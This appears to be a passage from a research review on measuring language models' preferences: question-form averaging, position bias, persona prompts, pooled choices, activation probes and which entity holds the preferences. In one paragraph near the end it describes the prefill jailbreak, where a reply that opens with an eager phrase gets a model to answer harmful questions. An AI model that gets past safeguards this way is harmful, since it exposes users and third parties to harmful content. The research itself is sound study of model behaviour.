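All four options assume that the experimenter can tell a change of form from a change of content. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over rewordings of moral dilemmas and separately tested changes to the dilemmas themselves. For example, they replaced anonymous hostages with "your family", spelled out the harm that breaking a rule would prevent, or described the victims' suffering more vividly. Most of these changes made models between 5 and 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action.

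Saving one's family is clearly a different choice from saving strangers. The vivid description is harder to classify, because the same people suffer the same harm. The model's shift is an inconsistency if the description counts as framing, but a response to something that may matter morally if it counts as content. In a survey of 132 people, the same change raised support for the rule-breaking action by 10.5 points.

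### Averages and the measures that accompany them

Scherrer and colleagues chose to average. They define the marginal action likelihood as the probability that a model chooses action $a$ when the experimenter draws the question form at random:

$$p(a \mid \mathcal Z(x)) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal Z} p(a \mid z(x))\, p(z).$$

Here $\mathcal Z$ is the set of question forms, $z(x)$ is question $x$ in form $z$, and $p(z)$ is the weight of form $z$. The six forms combine three templates with two orders of the actions, and all have equal weight. One template asks for a letter, one asks the model to repeat the action it would take, and one asks it to compare the two actions.

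Weighting the templates equally is the analyst's decision. As Scherrer and colleagues point out, a natural set of weights would require a model of how typical users ask questions, and different weights can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a model freezes the gambling friend's account with probability 0.9 under the letter template, 0.8 under the repeat template and 0.1 under the comparison template. With equal weights, the average is 0.60. If the comparison template gets half the weight and the other two split the rest equally, the average falls to 0.475 and the model appears to favor letting the friend gamble.

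Two further measures show what lies behind an average. Form-specific entropy is the model's average uncertainty within a single form,

$$\text{QF-E} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal Z|}\sum_{z} H\big[p(\cdot \mid z(x))\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits. With two actions, it is 0 if the model always chooses the same one and 1 if it splits evenly. Question-form consistency measures how closely the forms agree:

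$$\text{QF-C} = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal Z|}\sum_{z} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid z(x)) \,\big\|\, \bar p\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the probabilities under one form are from the average over all forms, $\bar p$. If every form gives the same probabilities, consistency is 1.

With equal weights, the entropy of the average equals QF-E + (1 − QF-C). The two measures therefore split a model's total uncertainty into uncertainty within each form and disagreement between forms. The next table shows both measures for four models that choose between tea and coffee in both orders.

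| Probability of tea, listed first | Probability of tea, listed second | Average | Form-specific entropy | Question-form consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

The first model chooses at random and the second always chooses the option listed first, but their averages are the same. The averages of the third and fourth models are also the same.

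Scherrer and colleagues applied these measures to 28 models and 1,367 scenarios in 2023. In the clear-cut scenarios most models chose the commonsense action, and in the ambiguous ones most were uncertain. Six of the smallest models were unusually uncertain even in clear-cut scenarios. Three of these, from OpenAI, strongly favored one action in each form of the question, but which action they favored changed with the form. The other three, from Google and the research group BigScience, were fairly consistent across forms but didn't strongly favor either action within each one.

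Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, clearly preferred one option in most of the ambiguous scenarios, with an average split of about 80 to 20. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.75. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences produced this agreement.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models largely lack the uncertainty found in 2023. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 newer models on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, using the same six forms. For 19 of the models, the median probability of the rule-breaking action was below one half, and newer releases from most companies leaned further toward following the rule.

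### Models that answer by position

A model can look certain under each order of the options but indifferent when the results are averaged across orders. Mazeika and colleagues found this pattern in leading models, though less often in larger ones. In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and 3,000 dollars, and it picked option A in both orders. In both orders, it picked the money when they raised the sum to 10,000 dollars and the car when they lowered it to 1,000 dollars.

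Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o answers "A" to express indifference when a question doesn't allow a tie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored "B" when it had no clear preference. The researchers therefore average the answers over both orders of the options, so that always answering "A" counts as an even split between the two options. As further evidence, they fitted a Thurstone scale with and without this averaging, and averaging markedly improved predictions of held-out choices for a wide range of models.

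Buchanan and Foster treat the same pattern as a position bias, an advantage in logits that a label or position has whatever portfolio it describes. Let $\Delta u$ be the logit of A minus the logit of B in one order, and $\Delta u'$ the same difference after the portfolios swap places. The corrected gap is

$$\Delta z = \tfrac12(\Delta u - \Delta u').$$

This works because $\Delta u = b + c$ and $\Delta u' = b - c$, where $c$ is the gap that comes from the content of the options and $b$ is the position bias. Half the difference is therefore $c$, and half the sum is $b$.

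Averaging the probabilities gives a different result from subtracting the bias, as the next table shows for a model that prefers the money to the car.

| Content gap, in logits | Position bias, in logits | Probability of money, listed first | Probability of money, listed second | Average of the two | After subtracting the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
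| 0.5 | 5 | 0.996 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Both corrections identify the same favorite, but averaging moves the probabilities toward one half, and moves them further when the bias is larger. Subtraction avoids this if the bias is constant, but it needs precise probabilities. In the third row, an experimenter who takes ten samples in each order will see "A" all 20 times in 86 percent of experiments, and those answers give no evidence that the model prefers the money. With sampled models, Buchanan and Foster instead estimated one average bias from all the menus together.

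### Indifference or bias

The evidence in *Utility Engineering* fits both readings. Suppose GPT-4o has a constant bias of 2 logits toward "A". It will then usually answer "A" in both orders whenever the logit difference due to the options' content is below 2, which could be true of 3,000 dollars against the car but not of 1,000 or 10,000. The better fit after averaging is also consistent with both readings, because a utility scale can't represent a preference for whatever comes first, so removing order effects should improve its fit whatever caused them.

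Buchanan and Foster measured how often position decided the choice between two portfolios by counting the pairs in which a model picked the same position in both orders. Their seven open-weight models never did this in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. They did it in 14 percent of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42 percent of pairs with equal fitted utility. (Buchanan and Foster write in the main text that the bias appears only when the portfolios are identical, but these counts contradict that.) The average content gaps in the three groups were 6.1, 4.2 and 1.8 logits, respectively. Again, both readings predict that position matters most when the content gap is small.

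A small change in the sum of money would be more informative. A chooser who is indifferent between the car and 3,000 dollars should prefer 3,100 dollars to the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at 3,100 and at 4,000 dollars, that could not mean the two options have equal utility, because the model presumably prefers 4,000 dollars to 3,000. The model might be unable to compare cars with money, or have a bias that outweighs a slight preference. The sums in the published example are too far apart to test this.

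A constant bias should be the same size in logits for every pair, including two copies of one portfolio. If a model instead uses a letter to express indifference, the effect should be much stronger for identical portfolios than for pairs where it has a preference. For a rough comparison, the last column below converts Buchanan and Foster's reflexivity scores back into logits, which gives a lower bound on the average size of the gap.

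| Model | Average position bias on pairs of different portfolios | Gap between labels for identical portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.38 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | over 10 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.3 |

For the first five models, the gap on identical portfolios is at least three times the average bias on different ones. Part of this difference could come from opposite biases that cancel out in the middle column. Qwen 3 8B, for instance, leaned toward the first option on the main set of pairs but toward the second, by about 1 logit, on pairs drawn at random. Cancellation is unlikely to explain the difference for Qwen 3 14B, which leaned toward the first option throughout the range of portfolios. So for at least that model, the bias doesn't seem to be constant.

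This partly supports Mazeika and colleagues, but it does not show that the models have learned to signal indifference. A network might instead amplify any difference between two options, and identical portfolios differ only in position. The results for Gemma 2 also count against their view.

A better test would give a model the same pairs as forced choices in both orders, and again with a neutral answer available. If the model picks "A" in both orders because it has no preference, it should switch to the neutral answer on those pairs and keep its choices on the rest. Khan and colleagues ran a similar test, in which GPT-4o declared no preference between any two countries' citizens, but they didn't check whether its forced choices on those pairs had followed position.

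Letting models reason first didn't remove the position bias. In the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, the bias grew, even relative to the effect of return on the logits. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first had the same effect as an extra 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and 14.4 points with it. The equivalent return rose from 2.9 to 8.2 points for Gemma 2 and from 3.9 to 6.4 for Ministral. Qwen 3 8B went from favoring the first option by 1.0 point to favoring the second by 1.9. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may be a rationalization of the bias.

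### Unstable answers and stable rankings

Studies that varied parts of a question's form other than the order have reached opposite conclusions. Khan and colleagues tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions at temperature 0. They found that reversing the responses or changing the reply format often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a shift of 0.114 would result if about a third of the answers moved one step in the same direction.

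They also tested preferences between job applicants. GPT-4o rewrote each of 600 cover letters in two opposing cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated the results. Switching between rating scales with four, five and six points significantly changed the ratings on five of the six cultural dimensions. Rating the letters separately instead of against each other changed the ratings on three dimensions, and so did asking the models to reason first. The effects of the scale were small, at most 0.088, while the largest effect of reasoning was 0.770.

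Some of these changes arguably alter the choice itself. People, too, judge two things differently side by side than one at a time, and a model that reasons before answering is deciding in a different way. Reversing a list of responses more clearly leaves the question the same.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they estimated for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were robust to changes in wording. They estimated the utilities again after translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors and odd capitalization, rephrasing the questions, or replacing the labels A and B with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. The average utilities correlated highly across the versions in every case.

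Both findings can be right, partly because they concern different quantities. A shift that affects all the items equally doesn't change a correlation. If reversing a list of responses moved every answer up by half a step, the two sets of answers would correlate perfectly, but their averages would differ by more than the standard deviation between countries.

The two studies also aggregate answers differently. In the main experiment of *Utility Engineering*, each outcome appeared in about 36 comparisons on average, usually with 20 answers per comparison, so each fitted utility is based on roughly 700 answers. By contrast, a single survey answer at temperature 0 can flip if the probability of that answer falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

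Even when the utilities under two wordings are highly correlated, some preferences can reverse, mostly between outcomes with similar utilities, as with the utilities fitted at different temperatures. The next table shows the chance of a reversal by the size of the gap between two outcomes' utilities under the first wording, assuming utilities are normally distributed. A gap of 1 is the typical gap between two randomly chosen outcomes.

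| Gap under the first wording | Chance of reversal, correlation 0.95 | Chance of reversal, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The choice of items matters for the same reason. A model will rank the kayak and the asteroid strike from *Utility Engineering* in the same order under almost any wording. If an experimenter used only similar outcomes, whose utilities vary a fifth as much, the same disturbance from rewording would lower a correlation of 0.95 to 0.43. Two versions of one cover letter are also close in utility, so we should expect wording to matter more for them.

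The same contrast appears within a single experiment by Buchanan and Foster, who used three prompts. With each prompt, all seven models ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above the alternative. Closer comparisons were less stable. Ministral's transitivity score fell from 0.994 with the original prompt to 0.893 with the compact list, and its estimated risk aversion fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. An investor who tested Ministral with the original prompt and then used the compact list would find that it accepts much more risk than it did in the test.

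## Choices made under different personas

An experimenter who adds the instruction "You are a retired teacher living on savings" to a choice between two portfolios leaves the portfolios unchanged but intends to change the model's preferences. If the model becomes more cautious, the instruction has worked. The same shift would count as an inconsistency if the experimenter had only rewritten the choice as a compact list, because a model with settled preferences should pick the same portfolio in either format.

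Andrews also counts contradictions between a model's answers to two paraphrases of one problem as violations, but does not necessarily count disagreements between roles. But some prompts are hard to classify. "As a careful investor, which portfolio do you choose?" could be a polite way of asking, or it could assign a persona with a low tolerance for risk. Experimenters should decide which before they see the answers, because otherwise they could explain away any inconsistency as a change of persona.

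### Default, separate or pooled

Many experimenters collect choices only from the default assistant, the character a chat model speaks as when nobody assigns it another. Others assign several personas and fit a separate utility scale to each one's choices. An experimenter could also pool the answers from all the personas into one set of choices, which may look like a natural extension of averaging over wordings.

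Pooling choices across personas is misleading when the personas disagree. Suppose a model answers as two personas, one that always ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice, and another that always ranks them in the reverse order.

| Measure | Tea-loving persona | Juice-loving persona | Both, pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea over coffee | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Coffee over juice | 100% | 0% | 50% |
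| Tea over juice | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Strength of preference | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycles in single answers | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Mixture of rankings | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The pooled choices look like indifference among all three drinks, although neither persona is indifferent between any two of them. The cycles appear if the experimenter draws a persona at random for each question. The mixture test can't reveal the problem, because a model that answers by coin toss also passes it.

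The pooled result also depends on how many answers the experimenter collects from each persona. If the experimenter collects three answers from the tea lover for every one from the juice lover, every pair splits 75 to 25, and the data seem to show a moderate preference for tea. With three or more personas, the pooled majorities can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox.

Pooling choices across personas can distort budget data in a similar way. Suppose one persona spends everything on apples and the other spends everything on pears, whatever the prices. Each has a CCEI of 1. In one week apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and in the next week the prices swap. With a budget of 9, the apple lover buys 4.5 apples in the first week, when 4.5 pears would have cost 4.5. The pear lover buys 4.5 pears in the second week, when 4.5 apples would have cost 4.5. If we attribute both purchases to one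 shopper, the CCEI is 0.5. With any other pair of swapped prices, the pooled CCEI would still be the lower price divided by the higher one, so it depends on the prices the experimenter set and doesn't measure how well either persona chose.

Experimenters can easily avoid this mistake because they wrote the persona prompts and know which prompt produced each answer. They don't have that information when a model switches between rankings on its own, as Chawla and colleagues think some models do.

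Fitting a separate scale for each persona takes more samples, and the sizes of the values can't be compared across personas because choices don't determine a Thurstone scale's zero point or unit. An experimenter can compare how two personas order the options, but can't conclude that one persona likes its favorite more than the other likes its own.

### Seven personas in one model

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. The researchers collected 6,000 tasks from sources that included real ChatGPT conversations, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They gave the model two tasks at a time, in random order, and it chose which one to complete. They then fitted a Thurstone scale to the choices.

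Each of the seven personas tested on Gemma had its own fitted scale. One was the Assistant, with no persona prompt. The other six each had a one-paragraph prompt: a mathematician, a strategist who craves power, a contrarian, a slacker who avoids effort, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character called Damien Kross.

The next table gives some of the correlations between the personas' utilities. The last column converts each correlation into the share of task pairs that the two personas' utilities rank in opposite orders, assuming the utilities are normally distributed.

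| Scales compared | Correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, with and without the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.975 | 7% |
| Mathematician and strategist | 0.51 | 33% |
| Assistant and evil persona | −0.146 | 55% |
| Slacker and evil persona | −0.27 | 59% |

The Assistant's and the evil persona's scales are closer to unrelated than to opposite, which would be a correlation of −1, so knowing that the Assistant likes a task barely helps predict whether the evil persona does. An equal-weight average of the two scales would describe neither persona well, because it would correlate at about 0.65 with each scale and order about 27 percent of pairs differently from each.

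These correlations depend on the tasks and personas chosen. Only about a tenth of the tasks came from the set of harmful requests, and a larger share would probably have made the evil persona's correlation with the Assistant more negative. Gilg and colleagues also chose personas that differed from each other, by grouping 15 prompts according to their measured utilities on 500 tasks and sampling from different groups. The personas people ordinarily assign to models may resemble each other more.

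A persona prompt also seems to leave some of the default preferences in place. The slacker's prompt is entirely about avoiding effort, but the slacker's three least preferred tasks were all harmful requests, as the Assistant's were. The evil persona's least preferred tasks, by contrast, included naming three types of renewable energy. A separate scale for the slacker therefore measures a combination of the persona's instructions and the Assistant's preferences on matters the instructions don't mention.

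### Shared signals without a shared ranking

All the personas might share some underlying preferences, which averaging could recover. Gilg and colleagues looked for such preferences inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict the Assistant's utility for each task. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

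They then gave Gemma the evil persona's prompt and applied the same probe without retraining it. If the probe had learned only which tasks the Assistant likes, its predictions should have correlated with the evil persona's utilities at about −0.146. The actual correlation was 0.243. The probe had evidently picked up a signal that changes with the persona, so tasks the evil persona favors tend to score higher under the evil prompt. But the correlation is still low, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities.

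The same pattern held for all 42 combinations of a training persona and a different test persona. In each, the probe predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did. The average correlation was about 0.44. In another experiment, strengthening the probe's signal on one task and weakening it on the other raised the prompted personas' average chance of choosing the strengthened task from about 5 to 95 percent.

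So Gemma seems to represent different personas' preferences in partly the same way, but the personas may still like different things. Gilg and colleagues checked whether the probes' errors leaned toward some common set of preferences, as they might if one underlying agent were playing every persona. The errors leaned mostly toward the preferences of the persona that the probe was trained on. After the researchers removed that influence, the remaining errors most resembled the mathematician's preferences, followed by the Assistant's, with Aura's and the strategist's about as close as the Assistant's. They conclude that there is no clear set of preferences independent of the persona.

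The test could only find a common core that resembled one of the seven personas, so it doesn't rule out a core unlike any of them. The evidence for shared machinery is also limited. When the researchers trained a sadistic persona into Qwen's weights instead of prompting for it, a probe trained on the Assistant correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and a probe trained on the sadist correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's. In the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, probes did carry over to eleven characters trained into the weights. Personas may be more separate in larger models, but the evidence for this comes from only one persona in one large model.

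### Simulated politicians and citizens

Mazeika and colleagues compared simulated politicians by fitting a separate utility scale to each one. They put a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before each forced choice and recorded the answers of Llama 3.3 70B. The lowest correlation they report between two politicians' utilities is 0.13, for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and the highest is 0.98, for Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. By the same conversion as before, the simulated Sanders and Trump would disagree on about 46 percent of pairs, and the simulated Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez on about 6 percent.

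A single sentence can therefore change a model's choices far more than the rewordings that Mazeika and colleagues tried, under which utilities remained highly correlated. Whether a correlation of 0.13 is low for two politicians depends on the options. Mazeika and colleagues' political comparison used 150 policy proposals, on which we might expect Sanders and Trump to be clearly opposed. But the example prompt they print with the correlations is about saving a child or an AI company's model. Most people agree about a great deal on general outcomes like these, so 0.13 would mean a large difference.

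In another experiment, the researchers pooled personas to measure the preferences of a group, a simulated assembly of US citizens. They used profiles drawn from census data, with details such as age, occupation and state. Six simulated citizens voted on each of 12,746 questions, and the share of votes for an option became its choice frequency. Pooling is appropriate here because a 50-50 result is supposed to mean that the assembly is divided.

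Six votes is a small sample. If the simulated population were evenly split on a question, the vote would still come out 5 to 1 or 6 to 0 about 22 percent of the time. The researchers also drew new citizens for each question, so nobody can check whether any one citizen chose consistently.

After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to reproduce these frequencies, its agreement with the assembly's majorities rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The trained model's probabilities don't include the labels, so an experimenter who sees a probability of one half can't tell whether the model learned a divided vote or has no preference.

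### Whether the persona takes effect

A separate scale for each persona is accurate only if the model answered as that persona, which isn't guaranteed. When Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma the evil prompt and asked what makes a meaningful life, it sometimes refused the role and answered as a harmless assistant. If this also happened in some of the task choices, the scale fitted for the evil persona would partly reflect the Assistant's preferences, and the two personas would look more alike than they are.

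*ANIMASK* (2026) measured how often a persona prompt determined what characters did in simulated stories. At roughly one decision point in four, the persona favored a different action from the one the model favored without it. At those points, the persona determined the action 54 to 68 percent of the time for five of the models, but 36 percent of the time for Gemini. These figures may be too high for personas in general, because the analysis excluded characters that failed a check for whether the persona was present. The share that failed ranged from 17 percent for GPT to 34 percent for Qwen.

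A persona can also change a model's answers without making them resemble those of the people it is named after. *Randomness, Not Representation* prompted models to answer survey questions from the perspective of particular cultures. Even with optimized prompts, the answers were erratic and unlike those of people from those cultures. A scale fitted to a model's choices under the prompt "You are Joe Biden" describes how that model plays Biden. Using it as evidence about Biden himself would require comparing it with his own choices.

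*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compared the choices models made under different personas with the personas' instructions. It used 24 profiles that told models how much to care about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims conflict, such as one about sharing a limited resource. For each persona, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to each aim, how far ahead it planned, and how reliably it took the action it valued most.

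The estimated weights broadly followed the instructions, but how closely varied with the aim, the model and the game. Weights estimated from 15 standard preference tests did not consistently predict play in the games, so even a scale fitted to a single persona may apply only to the kind of choice it was estimated from. Estimating reliability separately is also useful, because a persona that makes a model more erratic would otherwise look like one that weakens its preferences.

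### Expert roles and consistency

A persona can change what a model prefers without making its choices less consistent. Choices made under a selfish persona and under a generous one can each satisfy GARP. GPT-3.5's CCEI stayed the same when Chen and colleagues assigned it different demographic roles.

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports the opposite for expert roles. Wen used system instructions to give OpenAI's o1-mini each role, then had it do the same budget task with two products, A and B. Each role had 100 runs of 25 rounds. The biotechnology expert's instructions emphasized safety and compliance, and the economist's emphasized utility maximization and game theory. The last row of the table is Wen's summary of the earlier GPT-3.5 experiment.

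| Role | GARP violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent, listed as "new" | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 0.873 |

Wen concludes that specialization makes choices less rational, and Andrews cites the result as a substantial reduction in GARP compliance. The violation counts don't support this. The biotechnology expert had fewer violations than the first basic agent, and the two basic agents differ by 29 violations, more than the first differs from either expert. Only the CCEI is clearly lower for the expert roles.

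The CCEI figures also have problems. The violation counts appear to be the number of runs, out of 100, with at least one violation. If so, the biotechnology expert had 12 runs with no violations. Each has a CCEI of 1, so together they contribute 0.12 to the average of 0.127, and the other 88 runs must have averaged about 0.008. With two goods and a fully spent budget, a score that low is possible only if a product's price varies more than a hundredfold between rounds. On the same reading, GPT-3.5 had 97 runs without violations, so its average should be at least 0.97, but the reported figure is lower. That figure also contradicts the much higher averages that Chen and colleagues published.

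The scores contain an error, such as zeros for runs that the software couldn't process, unless the counts measure something else. Wen's table is therefore weak evidence that expert roles reduce consistency, though they may well do so, especially when the role gives no guidance on how to choose between products A and B. A better test would include published role prompts and allocations, and several runs of each role to show how much the scores vary under the same setup.

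### The default assistant

Developers train chat models to speak as a helpful assistant, so an experiment without a persona prompt still measures the preferences of that trained character. Base models have no such default persona. In *ANIMASK*, a model without a persona prompt inferred a character from the story so far.

The baseline also differs between studies. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma only the tasks. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 act as a human decision maker, which is already a role. Wen used a basic agent with its own system instructions. If choices differ between two of these baselines, the difference could come from the models or from the prompts.

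Adding the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." made little difference to the Assistant's measured preferences, at least for Gemma. Across 200 tasks, the preferences measured with and without it had a correlation of 0.975. When Gilg and colleagues left out one of their five task sources and refitted the utilities of the remaining tasks, the correlations with the original utilities ranged from 0.931 to 0.990, so adding the sentence changed the measured preferences no more than some changes to the task list did. Other models may be more sensitive, and a company's chat app may add much longer instructions. Experimenters should therefore report the exact system prompt, or state that there was none, and note whether they used an app or a direct connection to the model.

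The best reason to give the default assistant persona special status is that most users interact with it. Developers also deliberately shape it, and researchers can test it without having to decide which of the many other possible personas to include. If someone asks what a chat model prefers without mentioning a role, the default assistant's choices are the most useful answer.

But many users meet a model in a role other than the default Assistant, because businesses write their own instructions for the agents they deploy. None of the six prompted personas in Gemma had utilities that correlated with the Assistant's above about 0.45. At that correlation, two utility scales order roughly 35 percent of pairs differently. A company that planned to use a persona like the strategist as a negotiating agent would learn little about that persona's choices from testing the default. It should fit a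 separate scale with the agent's prompt in place.

The default persona, the Assistant, may also be only one of many characters the model can produce. In the search for shared preferences, the Assistant was no closer to a common center than several other personas. This leaves open whether the preferences belong to the model or to the character, but it is a reason not to treat the Assistant's choices as the model's true preferences and other personas' choices as distortions of them.

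## Which entity the preferences are attributed to

Suppose an experiment finds that Gemma prefers writing a poem to writing a phishing email. "Gemma" could mean the trained weights, the assistant character that speaks by default, or the one conversation in which the choice took place. Philosophers use the term "individuation problem" for the question of which of these, if any, has the preferences. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that the problem arises even for someone who regards a model's mental states as a useful fiction. An experimenter therefore faces it even without believing that models have minds.

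### Candidates and the conventions that fit them

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) cites a list of six coherent ways to think of an AI's self: the weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, and a system together with its surroundings. Five candidates matter most for choice experiments, and each best fits a different convention.

| Candidate | Convention that fits it best | Where the match is loose |
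|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | Token probabilities, collected over many prompts and personas | Every reading also depends on a prompt, and an average over personas may describe none of them |
| The default assistant | Answers collected with no persona prompt | The model can drop the character, and the character's preferences can show up outside its own replies |
| A single conversation | Several answers from one session, scored as one participant | Many experiments ask one question per conversation, which leaves no consistency to check |
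| A population of characters | Choice frequencies, tested against a mixture of rankings | One chooser whose ranking changes between answers produces the same frequencies |
| The deployed system | Frequencies or modal answers from the product as users meet it | The company can change the instructions, the settings or the model without notice |

A particular computer is a poor candidate for the entity that has the preferences, because one chip can process many conversations at once and a single conversation can move between servers in different states.

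The weights and the deployed system are different candidates for the holder of a preference, because sampling temperature affects only the system's choices. Raising the temperature makes a model that leans toward tea choose coffee more often, although its logits stay the same. If the preference belongs to the weights, it is equally strong at every temperature. But the owner of a shopping agent that runs at a high temperature will reasonably say that the agent has a weaker preference for tea.

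Researchers who take a model's most common answer as its preference assume that a single chooser persists across conversations, because they treat the less common answers as that chooser's mistakes. If each conversation is a separate chooser, the less common answers are other choosers' preferences, and the most common answer is the preference shared by the largest number of choosers.

### One changing chooser or many fixed ones

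Suppose half of a model's conversations follow the ranking tea, coffee, juice and the other half follow the reverse. If an experimenter asks one question per conversation, the answers look like those of the two pooled personas, with every pair split 50-50 and cycles in 25 percent of sets of three, even though no single conversation would produce a cycle. A chooser that randomly picks one of the two rankings for each question would produce the same frequencies, as would one that tosses a coin. Running more of these one-question conversations won't distinguish the three cases.

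Asking about all three pairs in one conversation might show whether a model has a fixed ranking. But its earlier answers are in the context and may make its later ones consistent with them, so it could look as if it had a fixed ranking all along. The next table compares the predictions.

| What happens within a conversation | Cycles within one conversation | Chance of coffee over juice, after tea over coffee |
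|---|---|---|
| One of the two rankings lasts the whole conversation | 0% | 100% |
| The model draws one of the two rankings for each question | 25% | 50% |
| The model answers at random but never contradicts itself | 0% | 50% |

The absence of cycles is therefore weak evidence of a lasting ranking. The last column is more informative, because a consistent chooser who picks tea over coffee could still prefer either coffee or juice. If the first answer still predicts the second, the model is doing more than avoiding contradictions. With an open-weight model that answers in one letter, an experimenter can measure this without sampling by writing the first answer into the transcript and reading the probability of each answer to the next question.

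The way language models work rules out one version of the population. Two fresh conversations with the same prompt start from the same weights and the same text, so apart from rounding they have the same probabilities for every possible first token. They can't already hold different rankings at that point. A ranking that only half the conversations follow has to enter through the sampled tokens, for example when a model starts its reasoning with taste in one conversation and price in another. (A company could still create differences in advance, by adding stored information about each user or by sending some conversations to another model.)

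Pooling a model's choices from fresh conversations is more like rolling a thousand copies of one loaded die once each than like pooling the answers of people who already disagree about snacks. The pooled frequencies describe every copy, but they don't show whether a model that chooses tea over coffee at the start of a conversation will keep to one ranking for the rest of it.

Some evidence suggests that the earlier part of a conversation can keep a model in character. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had gradually turned into Aura, a character that claims to be conscious. They left the text unchanged but shifted the internal activations stored for the model's own earlier words about 15 percent toward the assistant. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered one called itself a language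 model every time. On twelve other questions, the change lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (fully assistant) to 9 (fully Aura). This preliminary experiment tested only one model, and it examined how a character describes itself rather than how it chooses between options.

Earlier text also influences later answers in ways that have little to do with preferences. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note that people commonly get a model to answer a harmful question by starting its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you", because only a helpful continuation is consistent with that opening. But they also describe a model contradicting its earlier text: Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then reversed itself a line later. Song and colleagues found that models' choices between gambles fit a mixture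 of rankings less often when the models were given a record of their own ten most recent choices.

In an experiment close to the test we need, Slama and colleagues had five models rank 36 entities in a single response, five times each, and compared the combined result with a ranking from pairwise questions. The correlations were 0.91 to 0.92. If half the responses had reversed the order of the other half, the combined ranking would have been close to a tie, so most conversations must have shared broadly the same order. But the correlations use one value per entity, so they don't show how much the five responses differed. And because a written list can't contain a cycle, the experiment doesn't show whether separate choices within one conversation would be consistent with each other.

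### Preferences of the model or of a character

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems because a single utility scale fits their choices well. This attributes the preferences to the model itself. But the same Llama weights produced only weakly related utilities when prompted to play Bernie Sanders and then Donald Trump. If the weights have a single value system, it has little influence on what the model chooses when playing a role.

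A defender of their conclusion could answer that people also play roles without giving up their own values. But we learn an actor's values from how the actor behaves when not acting, and it isn't clear that a chat model is ever out of role. Without a persona prompt, it speaks as the trained assistant, which may be another role. Gilg and colleagues found no clear set of preferences independent of the persona.

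Beckmann and Butlin trace the opposite view to janus, a pseudonymous writer who described pretrained models as "simulators" in 2022, and to a 2023 paper on role play by Murray Shanahan and colleagues. On this view, the network can produce a vast range of characters to suit the context but is not itself much like an agent. The characters may also be too numerous and short-lived to count as individuals. A choice frequency would then measure how often the network produces a character who picks tea, and the preference might not belong to anyone.

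Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare a pretrained model to an author who has learned to portray many kinds of people. Later training refines the author's idea of one character, the Assistant, whom users mostly interact with. They think it makes sense to attribute preferences and goals to the Assistant, as we do to characters in a novel, but that it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network.

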